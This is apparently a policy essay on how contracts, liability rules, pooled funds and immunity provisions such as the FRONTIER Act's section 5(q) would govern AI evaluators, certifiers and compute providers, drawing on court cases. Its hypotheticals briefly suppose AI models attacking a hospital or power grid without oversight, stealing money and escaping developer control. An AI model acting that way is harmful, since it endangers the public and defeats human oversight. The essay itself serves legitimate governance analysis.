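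TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone.

In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. The directive required the certifier to inspect the manufacturer's premises and periodically check its quality system, and allowed it to do more. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the law, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations, which included suspending or withdrawing a certificate where appropriate. The court reasoned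 that those obligations would be "a dead letter" if the certifier were free to ignore such evidence.

New York's judges took the opposite approach and refused to add an unwritten duty to a contract between financial companies. The European judges inferred a duty to stay alert from the purpose of a safety law. They also set a much lower threshold for that duty. A certifier has to respond to evidence that a device *may* be illegal, without waiting for formal notice of a proven breach.

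A patient can still struggle to prove that the certifier had such evidence. Schmitt's best evidence was in PIP's invoices, which TÜV had no general duty to read and no reason to open unless something else looked suspicious. An evaluator with limited access to a developer's files could make the same argument. Adding a few random checks of the underlying records to the list of duties would reduce the problem, because a developer hiding something could not be sure which files the evaluator would ask for.

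The court held that whether patients could get damages was a matter for national law. The directive required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but that requirement alone didn't give patients a right to compensation. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later in 2017 because she hadn't shown that TÜV had breached its duties. In another implant case in 2020, the same German court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

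French courts went further. The National Law Review reported that claimants had won verdicts against TÜV in France even before the European ruling. One appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court set that decision aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, and litigation over individual women's compensation continued. The French and German courts applied the same European list to the same manufacturer, so a statutory list of duties gives a certifier less certainty than it might expect.

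### When a court will ignore the clause

A clause has limits even between the parties who signed it. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), according to Cetient's *Sommer v Federal Signal Corp*, the chief engineer of a New York building called Holmes, the company that monitored its fire alarm, and asked it to put the system back in service. The system was already in service, but the dispatcher apparently misunderstood and took it out of service. About eight minutes later, a fire signal came in. The plaintiffs said the resulting delay let a small fire grow out of control, and the damage exceeded $7 million.

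Holmes's contract with the building's owner excused it from liability for negligence. Konon (1994), in *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, explains that the clause protected Holmes from claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, because the public has a strong interest in competent fire monitoring. For the same reason, Holmes owed a duty of care beyond its contractual duties.

The clause also gave Holmes less protection from its co-defendants than from its client. If the owner had to compensate its tenants, it could claim contribution from Holmes only for gross negligence. Konon reports that the companies that designed, installed and inspected the alarm could claim contribution for ordinary negligence. An evaluator's list of duties, like a liability cap, may therefore block the developer's claim but not a compute provider's.

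New York courts describe gross negligence as conduct that shows "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc.*, Judge Ciparick (2012) applied this test to a burglary. Over a weekend, thieves spent several hours cutting into a bank's vault with blowtorches and took about $590,000 in cash and $927,000 of property from customers' safe-deposit boxes. Nobody called the police until staff arrived on Monday. Two security companies had each limited their liability to $250.

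According to the bank, both companies had known for weeks, if not months, that the equipment was malfunctioning. The telephone line had failed 17 times in three months, and the companies had neither investigated nor told the branch. The court held that these facts, if true, would amount to gross negligence and defeat the $250 limit. In *David Gutter Furs* (1992, reproduced by Justia), the claimant said only that an alarm company should have installed more sensors and made a further inspection. The court enforced the clause because this was at most ordinary negligence.

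Failing to act on a known warning isn't always gross negligence, however. In a New York appeal ruling published by law.co, an employee twice failed to respond to a signal of a possible burglary, even though the equipment sounded a reminder every hour. The judges called this "clearly ordinary negligence" and enforced the contract's limit on liability. Such a limit may therefore still protect an evaluator whose engineer misses two alerts in one night, but it probably wouldn't protect one whose manager ignores a known fault for two months.

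California's rules are especially relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based there. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, "whether willful or negligent". The state's courts also generally refuse to enforce releases from future gross negligence. For some services that the public depends on, such as hospital care, they reject releases from ordinary negligence too. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 also prevents a contract from capping damages for wilful injury, though parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

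The words about violations of law could become more important as California regulates auditors. For example, AB 1405 will require registered auditors to stay independent. A clause that leaves independence off its list of duties should not excuse an auditor who breaks that rule.

In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The business can exclude or limit negligence liability for other losses only if doing so is reasonable. If the contract caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers what the business could afford and whether it could have bought insurance. A small evaluator could use both factors to defend a low cap.

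The Act covers notices as well as contracts, so it can apply to a disclaimer printed in a published report. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation. He missed a dangerous chimney, which later collapsed. The House of Lords held that he owed the buyer a duty of care and that his disclaimer was unreasonable. The Act also applies to wording that denies the duty instead of excluding the liability, so an evaluator can't avoid the Act by replacing "we are not liable for careless testing" with "we have no duty to test carefully".

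A real limit on the job is different from a disguised exclusion of liability. An evaluator that agrees to test only weight limits, and charges for and reports on only those tests, has not excluded liability for the doors, because it never agreed to test them.

### A clause for an evaluator

A short clause for the lift contract could combine the bond trustee's list with the certifier's duty to respond to warning signs:

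> 1. The evaluator will use reasonable care to run the 200 weight-limit tests in the schedule on the named version of the model, and will report every result.
>
> 2. The evaluator has no duty to look for other dangers and will state this in its report.
>
> 3. If anyone working on the evaluation sees specific evidence of a serious danger, whether or not the schedule covers it, the evaluator will tell the developer's safety officer within 24 hours. If the danger continues, the evaluator will also tell the relevant public authority.
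>
> 4. Nothing in this clause limits liability for fraud, gross negligence or personal injury, or affects the rights of people who have not signed it.

Suppose first that an engineer runs the weight tests on the wrong settings. The evaluator reports that the model passed, and an overloaded lift later falls. The list does not protect the evaluator, because the evaluator promised to run these tests carefully. The list helps the developer and anyone injured in the lift, because a precise promise makes it easier to prove what the evaluator agreed to do and how it failed to do it. A separate liability cap might still limit what the developer can recover.

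Now suppose nobody notices the fault in the doors. The developer's claim fails under paragraph 2. The man who fell also has a weak claim, unless the evaluator's report went beyond the list. If the report called the model "safe for use in passenger lifts", he could argue that the developer reasonably relied on that statement about the whole system.

Finally, suppose that an engineer sees the doors open onto an empty shaft during a weight test, writes "not in scope" in the log and carries on. This clearly breaches paragraph 3. Without that paragraph, the developer might lose, because gross negligence can defeat a limit on liability only if the developer first identifies a duty that the evaluator broke. The alarm companies in the *Abacus* case had promised to provide working security, whereas this evaluator promised nothing about doors. The developer could argue that "every result" includes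 anything dangerous that happened during a listed test, but after *IKB* a New York court might not read the contract so broadly.

The injured man's claim is less certain, because American law has no general duty to rescue. It would be stronger if the evaluator had reported seeing no other safety problems, knowing this was false. He could also argue that paragraph 3 was a promise to protect people like him, and that the evaluator carelessly failed to keep it. Adding a warning duty therefore increases the evaluator's exposure to claims from strangers, but only for dangers that its own staff have seen.

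| Event | Developer's claim without paragraph 3 | Developer's claim with paragraph 3 | Injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator runs a listed test badly | Strong | Strong | Plausible, because the evaluator took on this work |
| Nobody notices an unlisted danger | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless the report implied that there was no such danger |
| Staff notice an unlisted danger and ignore it | Uncertain | Strong | Stronger with paragraph 3, or if the report concealed the danger |

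### What should count as a warning?

How well the warning duty works depends on what triggers it. The mortgage trusts made the trigger so formal that a trustee could know about a widespread problem and do nothing. The European rule for certifiers is more protective because evidence that something may be wrong is enough to trigger it, but such evidence is very common in AI testing. An evaluator that had to investigate every strange output would have to do far more work than it had priced.

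Paragraph 3 is meant to avoid both problems. It requires specific evidence of a serious danger, not just a general worry that the model is unreliable. The evaluator only has to pass on what it saw, not investigate the danger. The 24 hours start when anyone working on the evaluation sees the evidence. If they started only when a senior manager accepted the evidence as proof, a slow internal review could postpone the warning indefinitely. The deadline for supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness.

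A duty that depends on knowledge can discourage people from looking, as with compute providers' checks on customers. An evaluator could tell its engineers to record only whether each test passed and delete everything else, so that nobody saw the doors. An exception in the Trust Indenture Act suggests a remedy. It allows a trustee to be protected for an honest error of judgment, but not if the trustee was negligent in finding out the facts. Similarly, the lift contract could require the evaluator to keep full logs and have someone read a sample of them. This would add another task to the list, and the evaluator could estimate its cost.

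Paragraph 3 also says that the evaluator *will* tell a public authority if the danger continues. Many evaluators would prefer "may", which would release them from confidentiality without obliging them to report anything. But they would then have only a right to report, like Google Cloud's right to suspend a customer, and an evaluator worried about losing its client might never use that right.

### A clause for a compute provider

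A compute provider could use a similar clause. It might promise to supply the chips, keep other customers out of the workload and secure the building. The clause would state that the provider has no duty to monitor what the customer runs. The provider would also promise to review within 24 hours any credible report that a customer's workload is the source of serious harm, and to restrict the workload if the report appears correct.

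If the provider carelessly lets a thief into the customer's account, it has done a listed task badly, and the customer can sue. If the customer's agent attacks a hospital and the provider doesn't know, the provider has broken no promise, and the hospital would struggle to show that the provider had a duty to watch. If the police identify the account and the provider's staff ignore them, the provider has broken its promise to review reports.

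But the customer is unlikely to sue over that last failure, because its own agent was causing the harm. The hospital has a reason to sue but didn't sign the contract, and contracts usually say that outsiders can't enforce them. The warning duty would be more useful if the contract let a victim enforce it, or if a statute imposed it. A provider would probably resist both, since it could face claims from any customer's victims. An evaluator's client, by contrast, usually wants to hear about a fault in its own product.

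### Affordable insurance and uncovered dangers

A list of duties makes insurance easier to price. Suppose an insurer estimates that an evaluator has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim for doing its listed tests badly. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, which an evaluator earning $600,000 a year could perhaps afford. Suppose the evaluator is also liable for any danger it could have found. The insurer might guess that the chance of a $200 million claim is anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, so the expected cost is between $200,000 and $10 million. It would probably charge near the top of that range or refuse cover.

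A list of duties reduces uncertainty about liability but doesn't remove it, because people who have no contract with the evaluator can still sue. The list narrows the work they can claim the evaluator took on, and it gives the insurer specific tasks to inspect. An insurer can check how an evaluator runs 200 weight tests, but not whether the evaluator would notice every possible danger.

The parties can get more certainty by deciding who buys the insurance. In the bank burglary, the contract of one security company, Diebold, required the bank to insure itself against theft and to claim only from its insurer. Ciparick enforced that term even though the bank had adequately alleged gross negligence. The other security company, ADT, had no such term and had to defend the claim. A developer could likewise insure its own losses and give up its claims against the evaluator. That would protect the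 evaluator better than a cap. The developer can probably also buy the insurance more easily, because it has more money and knows more about its product.

Such an agreement doesn't cover outsiders. In the burglary case, the court didn't let the bank claim for the property stolen from its customers' boxes. The injured man in the lift example would be in a similar position if the insurance paid only for the developer's own losses. To protect him, the policy would also have to cover claims by the public.

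Lists also make it more likely that nobody will check for a particular danger. The developer might hire one evaluator to test weight limits and another to test resistance to hackers, rent computers from a provider that promises only to keep them running, and leave maintenance to the building's owner. Each company could perform all its duties without anyone testing the doors. The developer would usually remain liable for the faulty model, so the gap might not matter to the injured man if the developer could pay. In the implant case the manufacturer was insolvent, and whether the women received anything depended largely on the certifier's duties.

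The developer also has an incentive to choose a convenient list. If it suspects the doors are unreliable, it can ask for weight tests only and then advertise that an independent evaluator has tested its model. Paragraph 2 makes that harder by requiring the report to state its limits, although the developer might leave them out of its advertisements. An evaluator can refuse a job if the list omits an obvious danger, but one with few clients may find that difficult.

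A legislature could prevent the worst omissions by setting a minimum list of duties. But a trustee's tasks change little from one bond to the next, whereas AI tests quickly go out of date. A list written in early 2026 might not have required anyone to check whether a model under test could reach the internet. By August, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and several other companies, omitting that check would have been hard to defend.

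## How would a trustee and an implementing agency share responsibility?

A developer usually chooses the evaluators that test its models, and sometimes pays them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, evaluators have told Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator in that position may leave out a warning even if nobody asks it to.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would put evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming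 tool. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture its fees and strain its other business with Anthropic. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (The Straits Times) reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter about embedded evaluators on the day of the announcement. The signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition that Accenture would struggle to meet.

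An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking fees. OpenAI gave METR, which relies on donations, about $400,000 of free model usage for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Shares can also create a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some evaluators will be former employees of AI companies, where staff usually must wait to sell their shares. Someone who left a developer last year could lose money by writing a damaging report about it.

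### Proposals for a common pool

Anthropic has said that in the long term, evaluation funding "should come from pooled or government sources". The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) suggests a common industry fund as one option. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, it also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones, particularly when the stakes are high.

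Koivula and Tlaie propose a more specific scheme, in which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. On their 2025 figures, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators and move each one to a different company after a set period.

If evaluators were paid from a pooled fund, a developer would no longer pay its evaluator directly, but a large contributor would keep some influence if it could leave. A company that pays $50 million into a $150 million pool could threaten to withdraw a third of the money after a bad report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Neither a voluntary pool nor a levy guarantees an evaluator access to the developer's systems, so the developer might still be able to punish an unwelcome finding by restricting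 access.

A pool would also make the fund, rather than the developer, the evaluator's client. Under California's *Bily* rule, the fund could then sue the evaluator for general negligence, but the developer could not. The developer would have to show that it belonged to the limited group the evaluator meant to guide.

Koivula and Tlaie want liability law to assign responsibility for AI harm clearly, but they don't divide liability among the bodies that would run their fund. No published proposal for AI evaluation appears to describe the roles of a trustee and an implementing agency in detail. International development funds have used both for decades. The trustee holds the money under a document that defines its powers and duties, and the implementing agencies spend it on projects and are accountable for the results.

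### How development funds divide the work

The World Bank is the trustee of several large funds that it calls financial intermediary funds. Governments contribute the money and a governing body decides how to use it. The Bank keeps the money safe and passes it to the organisations in charge of projects.

One of these funds, the Global Environment Facility, pays for work on problems such as climate change, chemical pollution and wildlife loss. Its founding document, the Instrument, defines each role (Global Environment Facility, 2023). A Council of 32 members, half of them from developing countries, approves the programme of work, directs the use of the money and arranges regular audits of the agencies that spend it.

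The World Bank, as trustee, serves "in a fiduciary and administrative capacity". "Fiduciary" means it must handle the money for the fund's benefit, not its own. "Administrative" indicates a narrower job than running the fund, since the Council decides what to pay for. In this respect the Bank resembles a bond trustee before a default.

The original implementing agencies are the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Environment Programme and the World Bank itself. Even after the Council approves a programme, the agencies "retain responsibility for the further preparation of individual projects". Suppose the Council approves $5 million to restore a wetland and UNDP takes on the project. The trustee has failed at its job if it sends the money to the wrong organisation, but it has done nothing wrong if UNDP's contractor drains the wetland by mistake. In that case, the Council will demand an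 explanation from UNDP.

The Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, has a similar structure. The governments that created it in 2010 decided that its trustee would administer the money only as the Board directed and be accountable to the Board. The Green Climate Fund's *Amended and restated agreement on the terms and conditions* (2023) renewed the World Bank's role as trustee, subject to a performance evaluation every four years.

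An organisation that wants to spend the Green Climate Fund's money signs two contracts. According to Global Arbitration News' *Climate finance under the Green Climate Fund* (2022), a master agreement sets general terms for the organisation's accountability and its use of the fund's resources. Once the Board approves a project, a second agreement applies those terms to it. The master agreement with the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, has separate clauses on the standard of care, on monitoring and on the "executing entities" that carry out the work (IFAD's *GCF Accreditation Master Agreement* (2018)).

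The World Bank is both the Green Climate Fund's trustee and an implementing agency that carries out projects with the fund's money. Bretton Woods Project's *As Green Climate Fund and World Bank sign framework agreement* (2019) reported continuing concerns about the Bank's role as nine jointly financed projects were set to go ahead. A trustee that receives money from the fund has less reason to question how recipients spend it. An evaluation fund could avoid this conflict by forbidding its trustee to carry out or commission evaluations.

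### A payment through an evaluation fund

Suppose four developers each agree to pay $25 million into an evaluation fund. Its board, on which the developers have a minority of the votes, decides which models to test. The trustee is a commercial bank, and the implementing agency is a non-profit that hires and supervises evaluators. One of the developers has built a model to control railway signals, and the fund pays for a test in five steps.

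1. The developer transfers $25 million to the bank, which keeps it in a separate account from its own money.

2. The board approves $2 million to test whether the model ever sends two trains onto the same stretch of track.

3. The agency works out which evaluators have the right skills, picks one of them at random and signs a contract with it.

4. On the board's written instruction, the bank sends the $2 million to the agency. The agency pays the evaluator half at the start and half when it delivers a complete report, whatever the report concludes.

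5. The evaluator sends its report to the agency and the developer on the same day. The agency checks that the report covers every promised test, then publishes it within 30 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

Six months later the model sends two trains onto the same track, and the collision injures sixty passengers.

**Misdirected money** is the easiest failure to resolve. If a fraudster emails the bank new account details and a clerk sends $2 million without checking them, the bank has done a listed task badly and owes the fund the money. If the board supplied the wrong details, the bank followed its instructions and the fund bears the loss, unless it can recover the money from the board members. If the agency spends $300,000 of the grant on new offices, it must repay that amount. The bank would share the blame only if its duties included checking the agency's spending.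 These claims belong to the fund, so they don't compensate the passengers.

**An unqualified evaluator** is mainly the agency's responsibility, because the agency chose it. Under section 411 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly hires an incompetent contractor for work that is dangerous unless done skillfully can be liable to third parties who are physically harmed. If the agency never noticed that the evaluator had no railway engineer, the passengers could sue the agency. The agency might reply that the board wrote the selection criteria and didn't require a railway engineer.

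An evaluator can also become unqualified later, for example if its only railway engineer leaves. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) has to monitor its agencies for similar reasons. Its *Strengthening the GEF Partnership* proposed that, from July 2026, continuous monitoring replace periodic reviews of whether agencies meet financial, social and environmental standards.

**A negligent test** is the evaluator's responsibility, as it would be if the developer had hired the evaluator directly. The agency is the evaluator's client, so the passengers could usually sue it only for its own mistakes, such as accepting a report that left out half of the promised tests. The agency could promise the fund to take responsibility for the evaluator's work as if the agency had done it. That promise would help the fund recover its $2 million but would not normally give the passengers a claim.

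The pool could make it harder for the passengers to sue the evaluator under section 324A, because they would probably need to show that the developer relied on the evaluator's work. A developer that neither ordered the test nor chose who ran it could say that it had relied only on its own engineers. That would be a strange claim if the developer had advertised the report, and it would leave the developer as the obvious defendant. Anthropic accepts that outside evaluators don't take over its responsibility for the safety of its models, which it writes "remains our responsibility" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

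Responsibility for **an ignored warning** is the hardest to assign. Suppose the evaluator found the fault and told the agency on 3 June, and the agency put it on the agenda for the board's next meeting. The Global Environment Facility's Council meets twice a year, and a board with the same timetable might not meet until December. The bank may also have heard about the fault, but its duties are financial. Everyone would have followed the rules without telling the railway about the fault.

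A development fund can withhold the next payment from a dangerous project, which may stop the work. An evaluation fund pays for the test and not for the model, so withholding money would stop the test while the trains kept running. Its rules would therefore need a duty to warn, like the one in the lift contract. If the evaluator has not warned the railway and its regulator within 24 hours, the agency should have to do so.

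| Failure | Who answers to the fund | Who might be liable to the passengers | What nobody may be responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong place | Whichever body made the mistake | Probably nobody | Checking the agency's spending between audits |
| The evaluator is unqualified | The agency | The agency and the evaluator | Asking for a skill that the board's criteria omit |
| The evaluator tests badly | The evaluator and, if it promised, the agency | The evaluator; the agency for its own mistakes | Testing the model again after the developer updates it |
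| Somebody ignores a warning | The agency | The developer, if it knew; anyone who had promised to warn | Acting before the board meets |

The passengers might also seek compensation from the $98 million left in the fund. If a court let them take it, one accident could end every other test the fund had planned. The fund's founding document could set aside 5% of the contributions, or $5 million, for people injured after a failure by the fund's own bodies. That is far too little to compensate the victims of a serious train crash, but it could pay the premiums on a larger insurance policy.

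### When the trustee or tester has immunity

The passengers can sue the bank and the non-profit because both are private bodies. If an international organisation or a government did the same jobs, its immunity might prevent a lawsuit even if it had been careless.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) concerned a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent the project $450 million. An internal audit had criticised its supervision of the project. Local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in the United States, where it has its headquarters, saying that the plant polluted their air, land and water.

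A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but Congress has since allowed some suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The US Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations now have the same narrower immunity. The villagers still lost, because a federal appeals court held in 2021 that their case was essentially about harmful conduct in India and so lacked the necessary connection with the United States.

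The 1945 statute is only a default, and an organisation's own treaty can give it more protection. The United Nations has complete immunity unless it waives that immunity. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), Haitians sued over a cholera epidemic that they said UN peacekeepers had brought to their country. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, although the UN had allegedly offered the victims no other way to claim compensation. If UNDP ran the evaluation fund's projects as the implementing agency, the injured passengers probably could not sue UNDP.

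In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, roughly as they could sue a private employer. But it excludes claims based on "discretionary functions", which are choices that involve a judgment about public policy.

Two Supreme Court cases on safety approvals show how this exception could apply to AI testing. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire that started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 and killed most of the people on board. The claimants blamed the federal aviation authorities, which had certified this type of aircraft without checking every part of the design. The authorities relied on manufacturers to do most of the inspection and made spot checks. The Court held that the exception protected both this way of using limited staff and the inspectors who followed it.

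In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine and was severely paralysed. His family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. The Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific legal duty.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release, will also develop shared datasets and testing methods with Microsoft. If the center decides to use its staff to look for hacking and biological risks, and never tests railway signals, *Varig* would probably protect it from liability. If a regulation instead required 200 signal tests before the center could approve a model, and its staff approved one after 150, *Berkovitz* would help the passengers' case.

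Because the center works mostly through voluntary agreements, few of its duties are that specific. Congress could make the center easier to sue by giving it more specific duties. An agency that writes its own testing procedures has an incentive to keep them vague, because vague procedures leave it more discretion and therefore more protection from lawsuits.

Not every choice a government engineer makes is a policy decision. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business. Driving requires constant choices, but they have nothing to do with policy. An engineer who forgets to disconnect a test environment from the internet is arguably in the same position. The government could more easily defend a considered decision to leave the connection open to make the test more realistic.

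The Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation, which is a further obstacle for an investor who relies on a wrong government report. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal.

The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue British government departments for negligence, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't have general immunity in Britain. An American victim might find it much harder to sue in the United States. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. An Ohio company could meet the same obstacle if a model AISI was running in London broke into the company's servers.

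### Complaints without a lawsuit

Some immune organisations have created other ways for people to complain. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993. Two or more people who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed or is likely to harm them can ask the Panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Panel reports to the Bank's executive directors, and the Bank's managers propose a plan to fix any problems.

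The Panel investigates the Bank's conduct but not the borrower's, and it can't order the Bank to pay compensation. Its findings can still serve as evidence or embarrass the Bank into acting. In *Jam*, the audit by the International Finance Corporation's equivalent body strengthened the villagers' complaint but did not get them compensation.

A similar panel for the evaluation fund could find out why nobody told the railway about the fault in June. It would need a precise rule to judge the agency's conduct against, such as the 24-hour deadline. An instruction to "respond appropriately to concerns" would be of little use. The panel could also hear complaints from evaluators, for whom Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way to report interference. To investigate properly, it would need a right to see developers' records, which developers could grant as a condition of joining the fund.

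The fund could go further than the World Bank and let its panel award compensation without proof of negligence. If each of the sixty passengers received $100,000 towards medical bills, the total would be $6 million, more than the $5 million reserve. The fund would therefore need the insurance in place before it commissioned its first test. It could also hire a trustee or agency with immunity only if that body agreed in advance to waive its immunity for claims by injured people.

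## Should evaluators or their clients be shielded from lawsuits?

Private evaluators don't have the immunity that protects the United Nations, but a legislature could give them something similar. It could also protect the developers whose models they approve. If the law shielded only the evaluator, a victim could still sue the developer, which built the model and usually has far more money. Shielding the developer may leave the victim with nobody to sue except a user who can't pay or a small evaluator, and if the evaluator were shielded too, many victims would get nothing.

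### Immunity under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits under federal or state law over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The protection would depend on whether the IVO was licensed when it assessed the model, so losing the licence later would not expose it to claims.

The only exception allows a person who suffers a serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who dies, to sue if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They have to sue in federal court, and they can't demand the IVO's documents until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss the case. That is a serious obstacle, because the best evidence of what the IVO knew will be in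 its own files. Under the bill, an IVO that acted consistently with its duties under section 5 and with official regulations, guidelines and recommendations can't be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

Much of this language comes from the PREP Act of 2005, which protects companies and health workers that supply vaccines and other medical "countermeasures" during a public health emergency. The US health department's summary, ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*, describes immunity for losses "arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the use of countermeasures. Section 5(q) repeats those words, along with the phrase "exclusive Federal cause of action". In a suit against the drug company Gilead, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) quoted that phrase from an earlier ruling on the PREP Act.

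The bill also adopts the PREP Act's definition of wilful misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022), a defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. According to Trial Magazine, most PREP Act claims were unlikely to meet this test.

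But the PREP Act pairs its immunity with a government programme that can pay injured people's medical bills and lost earnings, or support their survivors, without proof of fault. The FRONTIER Act has no such programme. The PREP Act's immunity also requires an official declaration of an emergency or a credible risk of one, whereas an IVO's immunity would be permanent. A health worker who relies on official guidance as a defence must have reported the injury within seven days, a condition that section 5(q) leaves out.

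The FRONTIER Act is better for victims than the PREP Act in one respect, since it doesn't protect the developer of a model, while the PREP Act does protect the manufacturer of a vaccine. The FRONTIER Act also lets states keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims against a developer could continue.

### A careless report, a dishonest one and an unlicensed auditor

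Suppose an IVO assesses a model that manages computer networks and finds its safeguards against hacking adequate, but has tested an older version by mistake. Months later, the model attacks a power grid without human oversight, and 200 hospital patients die.

The families couldn't sue the IVO, because a careless mistake isn't wilful misconduct. Even a reckless mistake wouldn't be enough without a wrongful purpose. The families would have to sue the developer instead. The developer probably couldn't recover a share of the damages from the IVO, because the immunity covers "all claims for loss". A claim under the developer's contract with the IVO might also fail. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Immunity from Liability Under the US PREP Act for Medical Countermeasures* reports that the health department reads the PREP Act to cover contract claims as well as tort claims, and a court could read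 section 5(q) the same way.

If the IVO had known that the safeguards failed a test, and hidden the result to keep its client, the families could win. The IVO couldn't claim that it had followed the rules, because it must certify that its report omits nothing material. Keeping a client by deceiving the government is probably a wrongful purpose. But the families would still have to show that the danger was known or obvious, and so great that serious harm was highly likely, which one failed test might not prove.

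Suppose the IVO tells the same lie, but the model steals $3 billion from bank accounts and nobody is hurt. The banks couldn't sue the IVO even for fraud, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. The IVO could lose its licence and might face prosecution under other laws, but neither would repay the banks.

The bill also gives a dishonest IVO a better defence if its lie is discovered only after a catastrophe. If a journalist exposed the lie before anything went wrong and the developer's shares fell, investors could sue the IVO for fraud in the usual way, because there would have been no catastrophe. If the lie came out after the theft, the IVO could argue that the investors' losses related to a catastrophe and that it was therefore immune. A court might disagree. The National Law Review described a similar question as unresolved, namely whether the PREP Act protects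 companies that shareholders sue over misleading statements.

An auditor without an IVO licence would have no immunity. If the yearly compliance auditor carelessly overlooked a skipped hacking test, the families of the 200 patients could sue it for negligence, while the IVO that had approved the safeguards would be immune. Specialist subcontractors might also lack immunity, because the bill gives them the IVO's duties but doesn't clearly extend the immunity to a company without its own licence.

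The immunity also covers only catastrophic incidents, which must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On the most natural reading, a licensed IVO could owe full damages for a negligent report that led to 50 deaths, but nothing for one that led to 51. The model must also have done something on the bill's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, helping to create a weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a railway model sent two trains onto the same track through a simple error, the crash might not qualify, even if it seriously injured sixty passengers.

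| What happens | Claim against the evaluator |
|---|---|
| A licensed IVO is careless and 200 people die | Barred |
| A licensed IVO lies and 200 people die | Possible, with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct |
| A licensed IVO lies and a model steals $3 billion | Barred |
| Someone exposes a licensed IVO's lie before any catastrophe | Ordinary fraud law applies |
| A licensed IVO is careless and 40 people are injured | Ordinary negligence law applies |
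| An unlicensed compliance auditor is careless and 200 people die | Ordinary negligence law applies |

The bill may change before Congress votes on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rep. Lori Trahan was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. It is unclear whether her version keeps the immunity. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

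### Shields for developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government licenses. Each body would set technical standards and audit its developers once a year. In exchange, a certified developer would be shielded from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

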